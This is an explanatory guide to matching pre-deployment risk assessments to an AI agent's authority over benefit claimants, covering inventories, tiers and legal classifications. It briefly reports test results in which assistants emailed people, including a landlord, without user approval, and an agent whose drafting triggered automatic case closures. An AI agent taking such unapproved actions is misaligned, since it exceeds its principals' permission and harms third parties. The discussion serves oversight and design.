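# Sizing a pre-deployment risk assessment to an AI agent's authority over people

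## What an agent's authority over people is

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and uses tools to pursue a goal with limited human direction. A chatbot can explain how to claim housing support, while an agent can also fill in and send the claim. The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) describes such tools that guide people through complex benefits applications and help them act on high-stakes decisions.

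An agent's deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, while the developer is the one that built the model or the product. Before launch, the deployer has to find, test and judge what harm the agent could do, and to whom. This work, once documented, is a pre-deployment risk assessment, which many rules call an impact assessment. It concerns every affected person, meaning anyone the agent's outputs or actions affect, whether or not they use it. This includes, for example, a child in a household whose claim the agent handles.

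Usage of the word "agent" varies. In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD proposes distinguishing an "AI agent", a system that perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, from "agentic AI", which usually means several coordinated agents pursuing larger goals over longer periods. This distinction matters little to a claimant who has lost a payment. In *AI Agents in Action* (2026), the World Economic Forum treats cooperating agents as a single system when an organisation authorises them, and a risk assessment can do the same.

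Governments are at an early stage with agents. In *Governing with agentic AI* (September 2026), the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government wrote that nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI, and that the systems are now moving from answering questions and supporting decisions to acting. The group's members work in governments with different laws and technical capacities, but they agree that capabilities are developing faster than the governance needed to keep the systems safe. According to the OECD's survey in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area of government and 27 used it in public services, but only 14 required a risk assessment before deployment. The survey covers all kinds of AI and has no data for the United States or Germany, so it is a loose guide to how governments treat agents. In June 2026, Brian Peltier,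 the US Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, said agentic AI was ready for mission use, provided agencies pair it with rigorous governance and continuous testing, MeriTalk reported.

### Tools and permissions

The language model in an agent only produces output such as text, and the software around it turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. One tool might search documents, while another might update a database, send a letter or make a payment.

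Permissions limit what each of an agent's tools can access and change. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets out the main choices in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated to version 1.5 in May). A tool can be confined to a sandbox, isolated from every other system, or allowed to access the organisation's own systems or external ones. Within a system, it may be allowed only to read data or also to change it. A computer-use agent operates a browser and a desktop rather than a short list of tools, so it can take almost any action that a person at the same machine could.

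A list of permissions can still understate what a tool does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that drafts replies to the public and routes their cases. The agent's designers intended it only to draft, but the ticketing system also gives it the power to close cases, because certain replies automatically mark a case as resolved. During a surge of work, the agent starts triggering closures, so some clients get incomplete service.

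### Authority and autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure, or wait for approval at each step, has little autonomy even if it has many tools.

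In a risk assessment, an agent's authority over people has to mean what it is able to do to a person's money, rights, services, records or opportunities, whether by its own act or by shaping someone else's decision. Existing definitions are narrower. IMDA offers "authority" as another name for action-space, and the World Economic Forum likewise defines it as the permissions an organisation grants, up to the power to make binding commitments. These definitions suit an engineer setting up access controls, but they are too narrow for assessing harm to people, because an agent with no permission to change anything can still cause someone to lose a benefit. If it wrongly marks a claimant's bank statement as suspicious and a caseworker believes it, the claimant loses the money. The caseworker may well believe it because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without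 enough checking.

An agent can have a lot of autonomy and very little authority over people. The Government of Canada's guide describes four versions of an agent that schedules meetings. The simplest suggests times and leaves a person to send the invitations. The most autonomous watches for changes in the participants' availability and reschedules within set limits, passing only the exceptions to a person. About the worst even that version can do to anyone is schedule a meeting at the wrong time.

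The reverse case would be an agent that reads benefit claimants' letters, checks them against a written procedure and suspends payment whenever the procedure calls for it. The agent chooses almost nothing about how it works, but it can stop a household's income by misreading a date.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes one agent at five levels of autonomy while holding its model, tools and surroundings fixed. At the lowest level the user operates the agent directly, and at the highest the user only observes. The paper concludes that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make independently of how capable the agent is. *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (Larsen, 2025) extends this point to authority. Someone in the organisation chooses the agent's autonomy and authority, and can change either if the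 assessment goes badly.

The two properties also affect risk differently. IMDA counts autonomy among the factors that make an error more likely, and the scope of an agent's actions among those that make it worse, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) reports on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries, none of which said it had deployed agentic AI with unrestricted autonomy. That is mildly reassuring, but the payment-suspending agent above doesn't have unrestricted autonomy either. The paper also finds that near-term use is concentrated where outcomes can be checked and the consequences of errors are bounded or reversible, which is closer to a finding about authority.

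### Assessing a deployment, not just a model

AI labs usually run their own safety evaluations before releasing a model. They might test whether the model gives useful help with a cyberattack, or how reliably it refuses harmful requests. These results matter to a deployer, but they describe the model before anyone has connected it to a particular database or used it with a particular group of people.

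The gap is clearest when the same model is put to different uses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has worked with the nonprofit Code for America on a tool that answers caseworkers' policy questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. A caseworker can ask how a change in a client's income might affect their benefits and get a plain-language answer with sources. According to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026), the user gets "clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility". Another agency could give the same kind of general-purpose model write access to its claims system and have it refuse applications. The laboratory's evaluation of the model would be the same in both cases, but the possible harm to a claimant would be very different.

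A deployment assessment starts from how the agent will be used. Larsen argues that real assurance comes from testing an agent in conditions that mirror its deployment, including its tools, memory and users. Developers and deployers often have to do this together, because the developer knows the system and the deployer has the data and knows the setting. Deciding whether to launch also requires a risk assessment, which Larsen describes as determining what the evidence from testing means for safety and suitability. An agent that answers 98% of test cases correctly might be acceptable for drafting letters but not for stopping payments.

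The deployer owns this work, but several people carry it out. The World Economic Forum recommends that the owner of the deployment define what the agent is for and stay accountable for its results, while engineers set the technical limits. Subject experts, such as experienced caseworkers at a benefits agency, would judge what counts as acceptable performance. Risk, compliance and legal staff would approve the delegation and set the level of governance it requires. The Forum also wants each deployment authorised separately, partly because many agents in an organisation may share a model, and a single flaw in that model can affect all of them at once.

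### Three agents at one benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and is considering three agents. The information agent answers the public's questions from published guidance and changes nothing. The case-preparation agent gathers documents, fills in forms and flags inconsistencies for a caseworker, who decides the claim. The eligibility agent approves or refuses claims itself. The agency assesses each agent separately, as though all 100,000 claims would go through it.

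| Agent | Tools | People affected | Worst plausible result for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information agent | Search of published guidance; no access to claim files | Anyone who asks, and anyone they ask on behalf of | An entitled person reads that they do not qualify, never claims and goes without the benefit for months or years |
| Case-preparation agent | Read access to claim files and linked records; can fill in draft forms and attach flags | Claimants on 100,000 claims a year, and others named in their files | A false flag leads the caseworker to refuse a valid claim or start a fraud inquiry |
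| Eligibility agent | The same read access, plus write access to decisions, payments and outgoing letters | Claimants on 100,000 claims a year, and their dependants | An entitled household loses its income and then its home before an appeal succeeds |

Real systems resemble all three. Some US states are introducing chatbots that answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). The number of people such a tool affects is hard to know, because someone who gives up after a wrong answer never files a claim and so isn't counted in the 100,000.

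Michigan uses a tool similar to the invented case-preparation agent. Its health department has an AI case-reading tool that helps employees review SNAP cases line by line before benefits are paid, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The state has a financial reason to check cases this way, because a federal law now makes states pay a share of benefit costs based on their payment error rates. The case-preparation agent would probably have more autonomy than the eligibility agent, since it chooses which records to fetch and what to flag, whereas the eligibility agent can work through the legal tests in a fixed order.

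The eligibility agent is furthest from what official guidance recommends. The Government of Canada considers agentic AI best suited, in many of its own settings, to tightly scoped internal work in which public servants make the final decisions. Some agencies are still under pressure to go further. Ho, Martin and colleagues cite an understaffed state agency that claimed its system had taught itself all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog of claims in one month. But a system can clear a backlog quickly and still get many cases wrong. At the invented agency, an eligibility agent that wrongly refused one claim in a hundred would make 1,000 wrongful refusals a year.

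### Risk, reversibility and tiers

Inherent risk is the risk without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with them in place. Suppose the agency plans to have a caseworker read every refusal from the eligibility agent before it goes out. The inherent risk is the harm the refusals would do if no caseworker read them. The residual risk includes the harm from wrong refusals that the caseworker lets through.

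Reversibility is whether an action's effect on a person can be undone, how quickly, and at whose expense. That effect can last much longer than the change in the computer system. Staff can correct a mistaken refusal in the database in seconds, but by then the claimant may have borrowed money or fallen behind on rent. If the claimant has lost their tenancy, restoring the payment won't get it back.

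A tier is a risk class that fixes how much assessment and which safeguards an agent needs. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business automation company based in Singapore, sorted the tasks of its internal IT support agent before launch. The company scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos tiered individual tasks, mostly to decide how much autonomy to allow. A benefits agency can use tiers to decide how thoroughly to assess a whole agent, though that agent's mistakes would affect claimants, who had no part in choosing it.

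Proportionality means matching the depth of the assessment to the agent's authority. The deployer examines more before launch when the agent can do more to a person and when the effect is harder to undo. The information agent would therefore get a fairly short assessment and the eligibility agent a much longer one.

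## Listing what the agent can do to a person

Before deployers can match an assessment to an agent's authority, they have to write that authority down. Official guidance already recommends part of this work. In an addendum on agentic AI to its technical standard, the Australian Government says agencies should list every tool and resource an agent will use, specify how the agent may use each one, and restrict it to the ones it needs. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), from the state of New South Wales, advises agencies to define read, write and delete permissions before a pilot and to audit tool access before full launch. An inventory of authority covers what the agent can access or change, as these lists do, and also what could happen to a person as a result.

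### Making the inventory

The deployer goes through the agent's tools and permissions one at a time and writes down six things about each:

1. the action, described by its effect on a person
2. who would feel that effect, including people who never use the agent
3. the worst plausible result for one of them
4. how many people a single fault could reach
5. how soon the fault would show, both to the person and to the deployer
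6. whether anyone can undo the effect, how fast and at whose expense

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) recommends listing capabilities rather than tools, because many search tools do the same job, while a single connection to a code repository allows many different actions. Its list includes "official communication" and "business transactions", which would cover the eligibility agent's letters and payments, but it has no entry for deciding someone's claim. A refusal would fall under file and data management, along with reorganising a folder. The benefits agency should therefore write "refuses a claim" in its inventory rather than "updates the decisions table".

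*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues that permissions should name people as well as resources. For example, access to a shared calendar does not give an agent authority to cancel someone else's meeting. Similarly, the case-preparation agent may need to open a claimant's file, but that does not entitle it to use everything in the file about a former partner.

The number of people a fault affects depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. Suppose the eligibility agent misreads one bank's statements, which appear in 2% of claims, and refuses all of those claims. If the agency discovers this only after three months, through successful appeals, the fault will have affected 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 500 households. If staff check a sample of refusals and catch it after a week, it will have affected about 40. Each household learns of its own refusal within days but can't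 see the pattern, so the inventory needs to record both when the household learns of the refusal and when the agency discovers the fault.

For the three agents, the main entries might look like this:

| Agent and action | Who feels the effect | Worst plausible result for one person | Reach of one fault | When it shows | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information agent answers a question | The person asking, and anyone they ask for | Someone misses a claim deadline because the answer gave the wrong date | Everyone who asks about the same rule | Perhaps never, as nobody appeals an answer | Only if the agency accepts late claims |
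| Case-preparation agent reads files and linked records | Claimants and others named in the files | A violent former partner learns someone's new address from a misfiled document | Every claim with the same matching error | When the person is already in danger | No |
| Case-preparation agent fills in a draft form | The claimant and dependants | A wrong income figure cuts the payment for a year | Every claim with the same type of document | When the claimant checks the award, if they do | Mostly, with back payments |
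| Case-preparation agent attaches a flag | The claimant and dependants | A fraud inquiry holds up payment for months | Every claim that fits the mistaken pattern | To the claimant in weeks; to the agency when inquiries keep finding nothing | The agency can pay the money, but not undo the months without it |
| Eligibility agent refuses a claim | The claimant and dependants | The household loses its home | About 500 households in the example above | To the household in days; to the agency in months | Staff can correct the decision, but not restore the tenancy |
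| Eligibility agent changes a payment | The household that receives it | Rent money goes to the wrong account | Every payment in the same run | On payment day | In days, if the agency makes emergency payments |
| Eligibility agent sends a letter | The recipient | A wrong appeal date makes the claimant miss the deadline | Every letter with the same error | Often after the deadline | Only if the appeal body accepts late appeals |

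The last column follows Shi and DiFranzo's advice to judge "undo" by the consequence rather than the command. They also separate effects that someone can reverse from those they can only pause or compensate for.

A deployer that buys an agent may struggle to complete the table from public documents. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. They found that 40 clearly described the agent's tools, but only 2 clearly described a way to repair a bad action, and only 1 clearly described a way for someone to challenge a bad action. One primary coder classified the sources, and 46 of them were research papers, where there is little reason to describe complaints procedures. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what vendors have in place, but they suggest that the deployer will have to ask the vendor. Experienced caseworkers can fill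 in much of the rest, because they know what happens to a claimant after a refusal.

Sorting tools by access alone would be quicker. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, offers a simple grid that separates read-only tools from those with constrained or full write access, and trusted environments from untrusted ones. The case-preparation and eligibility agents would probably land in the same cell, even though only one of them can refuse a claim. Both have constrained write access, and both read documents that claimants upload, which could contain hidden instructions. NIST presents the grid as a starting point for a risk assessment, and it works well for that, particularly for spotting agents that outsiders could manipulate.

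### Singapore's risk factors

IMDA's framework describes risk as a function of impact, meaning how bad a failure would be, and likelihood, meaning how probable it is. It lists factors under each heading, and access to external systems appears under both. The framework doesn't sort the factors by who bears the harm, but a benefits agency can do so:

| Factor | What it raises | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
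| Domain and use case | Impact | Individuals, where an error costs someone money or a service; mainly the organisation, where internal business processes stop |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Individuals, for personal data; only the organisation, for its trade secrets |
| Scope of the agent's actions | Impact | Individuals, if the agent can change something about them; only the organisation, if it can change only internal settings |
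| Reversibility | Impact | Individuals, for a refused claim; only the organisation, for a purchase it can't cancel |
| Access to external systems | Impact and likelihood | Individuals, if their data leaks or an attacker alters their case; only the organisations involved, if the agent overloads a partner's server |
| Autonomy, task complexity and system complexity | Likelihood | Anyone the resulting error reaches |
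| Agent supplied or run by an outside company | Likelihood | Anyone the resulting error reaches; the organisation also has less visibility and control |

Keeping impact and likelihood separate helps when choosing safeguards. If the agency makes the eligibility agent follow a stricter procedure, the agent will probably refuse fewer claims wrongly, but a household it wrongly refuses will lose just as much as before.

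Two of the impact factors need rewording to apply to a benefits claimant. Under scope, IMDA contrasts an agent that can write to a database with one that can only read from it and so cannot change it, but a read-only agent may still affect the person in the record. Under reversibility, the framework covers changes to data or systems but not the claimant's loss.

The impact factors don't include the number of people at risk or how well those people could cope with an error. A two-week delay might only inconvenience one claimant but lead to another's eviction. IMDA says its list is not exhaustive, so a deployer can add both factors, whether or not it later turns the list into a numerical score.

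### Authority that a permissions list misses

An agent can also harm people through advice they rely on, rankings and flags that staff follow, side effects of allowed actions, and delay or silence. A list of permissions shows little of this, because the important step often happens outside the agent's tools.

When an agent gives wrong advice, the person takes the harmful step themselves. The information agent can't reject a claim, but its answers can affect whether and when someone claims and what income they declare. The inventory should list those choices, because the harm from wrong advice depends on which one the person gets wrong.

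An agent's rankings and flags affect people through the staff who act on them. The Government of Canada's guide warns that under workload pressure employees may begin to treat an agent's recommendations or rankings as decisions. The agency should therefore find out what a caseworker normally does after receiving each output. If the case-preparation agent puts complete claims at the top of the queue, a homeless claimant with a missing document may wait longest. The lack of a flag matters too, because a caseworker may give an unflagged claim only a quick look.

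A permissions list can easily hide this kind of influence. IMDA describes an agentic system at Bank of Singapore that reads customers' tax and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. The system has no authority to make decisions, and people review its work at critical points. These limits are sensible, but if the draft leaves out a legitimate source of income and the reviewer doesn't notice, the bank may still treat an honest customer with suspicion. An inventory would record that possibility even though the agent only produces a draft.

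#### Side effects of allowed actions

The ticket-closing agent in the Government of Canada's guide shows how to trace a side effect. Its permissions list might contain only drafting and routing. The deployer would have to follow both actions through the ticketing system to the automatic closure, then record the effect in the inventory as "ends a client's request".

The worst result is that an urgent request is marked finished and nobody deals with it. During a surge, one fault could affect every case that passes through the same step. Clients would notice only when nothing happened, while managers might see the number of open cases fall and think the agent was doing well. Staff can reopen a case, but the client will still have lost time.

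The guide also describes a better-prepared version of the same launch. The team puts the agent in a draft-only mode, in which it cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status. If it attempts an action such as closing a ticket, it pauses automatically and alerts the team. Staff have a stop button and a tested procedure for reopening cases. When the surge comes, the agent triggers closures anyway, and staff quickly detect them and reopen the cases. The Government of Canada presents this as a success, which is fair as far as the clients are concerned, but the draft-only limit evidently failed to block the ticketing system's automatic rule. The alert and the reopening procedure protected the clients, so relying on the label "draft only" would have left them unprotected.

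The case is an illustration and comes with no error rates. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for a related problem. It tested personal assistants that could send email and spend money in a simulated world of businesses and people. Some tasks contained a trap, such as a user saying "see what Dana thinks" about a draft without approving its release. Three AI models with only basic instructions contacted someone without approval in 32% to 55% of the runs with this kind of trap. In one example, an assistant emailed a landlord the user was only complaining about. Each time, the assistant was allowed to send email, and the recipient had never chosen to deal with it.

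The researchers work for Wajo AI, which sells one of the assistants in the test, and they designed the traps to tempt an agent into acting, so the rates don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. Their method is still useful because they checked the final state of every simulated mailbox and business, as well as what the agent reported. A benefits agency could do the same by running each allowed action in a copy of its systems and comparing every linked record before and after.

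#### Delay and silence

An agent can also harm someone by doing nothing. Suppose a claimant uploads a payslip under an unexpected file name, and the case-preparation agent keeps waiting for it and never passes the application to a caseworker. The agent has used no dangerous permission, and its log may contain no error. The claimant might assume for months that the agency is busy.

Safeguards can also cause an agent to fail to act. Olieslagers and colleagues found that one protection stopped Wajo's assistant from using its task list once an outsider had joined an email thread, so it couldn't record or follow up a vendor's reply there. For every action, the inventory should therefore include what happens to the person if the agent fails to take it. The simplest check is to compare the claims that enter with the claims that come out. After 30 days, say, someone should look for any claim that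 has neither a decision nor a named caseworker.

### Turning the inventory into limits

The World Economic Forum's playbook turns this kind of information into an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow. The profile's seven sections cover the agent's identity and scope, operating context, authority, the controls that enforce that authority, test evidence, monitoring, and sign-offs.

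In the section on authority, the deployer marks each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. Actions with serious consequences also go into a register, which states why they matter, whether anyone can reverse them, what checkpoint applies, who approves them and where to escalate problems. The deployer can take much of this from the inventory. Digital NSW similarly separates what an agent can do, what needs human approval and what must remain human-only. It adds that agents must not be able to change these limits.

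The agency might let the eligibility agent approve simple claims, require a caseworker to agree before it refuses any claim, and prohibit it from changing a household's existing payments. Approvals would still need a limit, because a wrong one can leave a household in debt when the agency asks for its money back. How well the caseworker requirement protects claimants depends on how carefully caseworkers check.

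Each line then needs something that enforces it. The World Economic Forum considers the controls fully designed only when every limit on authority has a defined technical enforcement point. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to instructions in the agent's prompt. An agent instructed in its prompt never to refuse a claim by itself still has the power to refuse one. The agency could instead let the agent's account record only "approved" or "needs review", and reserve "refused" for a caseworker's login. A cap on decisions per day would also reduce the number of people one fault could affect.

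Agents that call other agents need an extra rule. In the playbook, an agent acting on another agent's request may do only what both have permission to do, so the information agent couldn't get a claim refused by passing a request to the eligibility agent.

The inventory will often reveal permissions that the agent doesn't need. Removing one can take much less work than assessing it. If the case-preparation agent can do its job without records about former partners, an administrator can block access to them once. To keep the access, the agency would have to build realistic test files, check for leaks between cases, get a privacy review and repeat some of this work after each major update. Testing might still miss a rare error that puts someone in danger, while a properly enforced block would prevent the agent from causing that harm through those records.

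Cutting permissions has drawbacks, though the evidence from Wajo's assistant suggests they can be small. With its guardrails on, the assistant avoided violations in 94% of trap runs, compared with 88% without them, and completed 71% of ordinary errands instead of 70%. But Olieslagers and colleagues found that the privacy guardrail removed a detail the user had wanted to share in most of the messages it changed. At a benefits agency, a similar filter might remove the medical fact that entitles someone to extra support. After cutting a permission, the deployer should recheck the inventory to see whether the cut has created a new delay or omission.

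### What levels of autonomy leave out

A single autonomy level is not a substitute for the inventory. Feng and colleagues propose five levels based on the user's role, and illustrate them with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the research while the agent suggests searches and summarises documents. At level 2, the user and agent collaborate on a shared plan, and the user can take over any part of the work. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives preferences and requests changes but can't take direct control. At level 4, the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or sign-off for a consequential action. At level 5, the user only observes, with access to activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

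The levels work well for this example because the person who asks for the report is also the person most affected if it's bad. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether human or AI. When a caseworker starts the eligibility agent on a batch of claims, the caseworker is the user and the claimants have no role in the framework. Moving the agent from level 5 to level 4 would let the caseworker stop a bad refusal, but it would not by itself give the claimant notice, an explanation or a way to appeal.

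Feng and colleagues consider the stakes when they discuss which level suits a task. For example, they recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and see level 4 as suitable for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. But the level doesn't indicate the stakes. Shi and DiFranzo prefer to classify actions rather than give an agent one overall level, since the same agent can do both trivial and consequential things. The eligibility agent, for instance, might both send routine acknowledgements and refuse claims.

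According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science usually considers two parties, the agent and the programmer or user who gives it a goal. Agency law also considers the third party with whom the agent deals. The paper argues that third parties would stop dealing with agents if the people behind them could keep the benefits and reject liability for the harm. The risk of losing customers may push a company that sells through agents to accept liability, but a benefits claimant usually can't apply anywhere else.

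Feng and colleagues leave open how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The inventory can also help with this problem, because the benefits agency can use it to make that judgement itself. It can require approval for any action whose worst result for a claimant is serious and impossible to fully undo.

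## Sorting agents by legal and contractual category

The quickest way to place an agent in a tier is to check whether a law, a government policy or a supplier's contract already treats its use as high-risk. The deployer compares each action in the inventory with the listed categories, and a single match usually puts the whole agent in the higher class. The rules below bind different organisations, so no one agency would face all of them. The same three agents can be classified very differently depending on the wording.

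### The US test: a "principal basis" for a decision

The White House's Office of Management and Budget requires US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment, among other practices, before they launch a "high-impact" use of AI. Under its 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, safety, and access to housing, credit, jobs or critical government services.

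OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. The entry on benefits covers the ability to apply for critical services and benefits, decisions on those applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties. An agency that thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to its chief AI officer and normally publish a summary.

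The eligibility agent is plainly high-impact. Having a caseworker approve each refusal wouldn't automatically change that, because a use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

The information agent is probably not covered, because OMB's presumption concerns an agency's decisions and actions, and someone who gives up on a claim after reading a wrong answer has made that decision themselves. This is arguable, because the general definition does not specify whose decision counts and the benefits entry mentions the ability to apply.

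The case-preparation agent is much harder to classify. A footnote in the memorandum recognizes that AI can play a part in a listed activity without being a principal basis for the decision. Gathering documents would probably fit that description. A flag that leads to a fraud inquiry probably wouldn't, because the flag may be the main reason for the inquiry, even if the caseworker later refuses the claim on other evidence.

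OMB sets no threshold for "principal", so the classification depends on what caseworkers do with the output. If they accepted 95 of every 100 flags without opening the documents, the agency would struggle to call the flags a minor input. The agency has to classify the agent before launch, when it doesn't yet know the acceptance rate, but a pilot could measure it. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible.

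Agencies' own reports suggest that they read the test differently. They classed 445 uses as high-impact in the 2025 federal inventory, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). The department's list includes a tool that summarises clinical data and a voicebot for its call centre, which sound closer to the case-preparation and information agents than to an agent that decides claims. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts another 110 systems that agencies decided were not high-impact, although they fell into a presumed category. Agencies therefore rebutted the presumption for at least 19% of the systems it covered (110 out of no more than 555). Some of those decisions may well be right, as the footnote allows for them. FedScoop also found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses, which could reflect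 different work as well as different readings of the test.

### The EU's list and its exemption

The EU AI Act starts from a closed list of uses, Annex III. The European Commission explains that a system with a use on this list is high-risk under Article 6(2). Point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, intend to use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

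Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must be intended for at least one of these:

- performing a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
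- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performing a preparatory task for an assessment on the list

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

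The eligibility agent is on the list, and none of the four conditions applies to it. The information agent is not on the list if it only explains the rules. But if a visitor enters their income and household size and the agent replies that they don't qualify, that looks a lot like evaluating eligibility on behalf of a public authority, even though the agent has no access to claim files. The agency might avoid this by having the agent explain the eligibility conditions and leave visitors to apply them, though this would be less helpful to people who find the rules confusing.

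Whether the case-preparation agent qualifies for the exemption probably depends on what it flags. Gathering documents and copying figures into a form are preparatory work. Comparing a claimant's stated income with their bank records and marking the claim as suspicious seems to evaluate the person's economic situation or reliability. If so, it is profiling, and the whole agent is high-risk. A version that only reported a missing payslip would have a much better case for the exemption.

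The Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on public benefits. Several law firms' summaries of the drafts bear on the case-preparation agent:

- Human involvement does not by itself take a listed system out of scope, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway, so oversight can't also be a reason for exempting them.
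- In recruitment, a system may be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even though a manager formally decides, as DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes. A flag that heavily influences which claims a caseworker refuses seems closely comparable.
- Breaking a system into modules does not avoid the high-risk class, according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*. The agency therefore couldn't move the flags to a second agent and treat the first as exempt if the two still worked together.

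SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines are still the best available indication of how regulators will read the list.

#### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It added three paragraphs to Article 6, but they concern safety components and product certification, such as when AI in a machine counts as part of its safety equipment. The benefits category, the exemption and the profiling exception did not change. The amendment mentions agentic AI in a list of codes for the bodies that certify products, but this does not affect an agent's risk class.

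The change to registration matters more to a benefits agency. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or puts it into service under its own name. A provider must still document its reasons before using the exemption and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council called this registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they no longer require the provider to enter a summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the countries where the system is available.

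The database will therefore show which condition a provider relied on, but not why. A claimants' organisation might learn that the case-preparation agent performs "a preparatory task" without learning why the provider thinks its flags aren't profiling. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

The amendment also postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An eligibility agent launched in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties applied to it. A wrong refusal would do the same harm throughout that period, so the agency shouldn't wait for the legal deadline to put the agent in a high tier.

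### Canada's test: making or supporting a decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers more of the work that leads up to a decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out five conditions:

1. A federal department covered by the directive uses the system.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
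3. The system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
4. It replaces or assists human judgement.
5. It is in production, so its output affects real clients.

The case-preparation agent is clearly in scope, even without its flags. The guide's examples include summarizing client information for officers who determine eligibility, and presenting an officer with information from several sources. The agent would be out of scope only if it did something much more modest, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field.

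The directive also covers the eligibility agent, but it does not cover a system that only applies a straightforward legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. An agent limited to that rule might fall outside the directive even though it can refuse claims, and it could refuse an adult after misreading a date of birth. The agency could reasonably argue that the law leaves no room for judgement about the age limit, but reading a blurred document might still require judgement.

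The guide excludes a chatbot that directs clients to government websites. The information agent goes further by answering in its own words, but it is probably excluded too, because it doesn't support an officer's decision on a claim.

Canada and the United States also treat pilot projects differently. Canada's rules cover a pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, even a small number of them. This seems the better rule for sorting agents by their effect on people, because a claimant whom a pilot wrongly refuses loses as much as one wrongly refused after full launch. The American exemption for pilots, however, makes it easier to gather evidence before committing to a full launch.

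The Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive because of its founding law, so moving an unchanged agent there from a department would take the agent out of scope. The Government of Canada encourages departments to consider complying voluntarily when a system falls outside the directive.

### California and Colorado

California has two different tests. One is in regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, which apply to businesses. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a significant decision about finance or lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. "Substantially replaces" means the business uses the output to make the decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it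 along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

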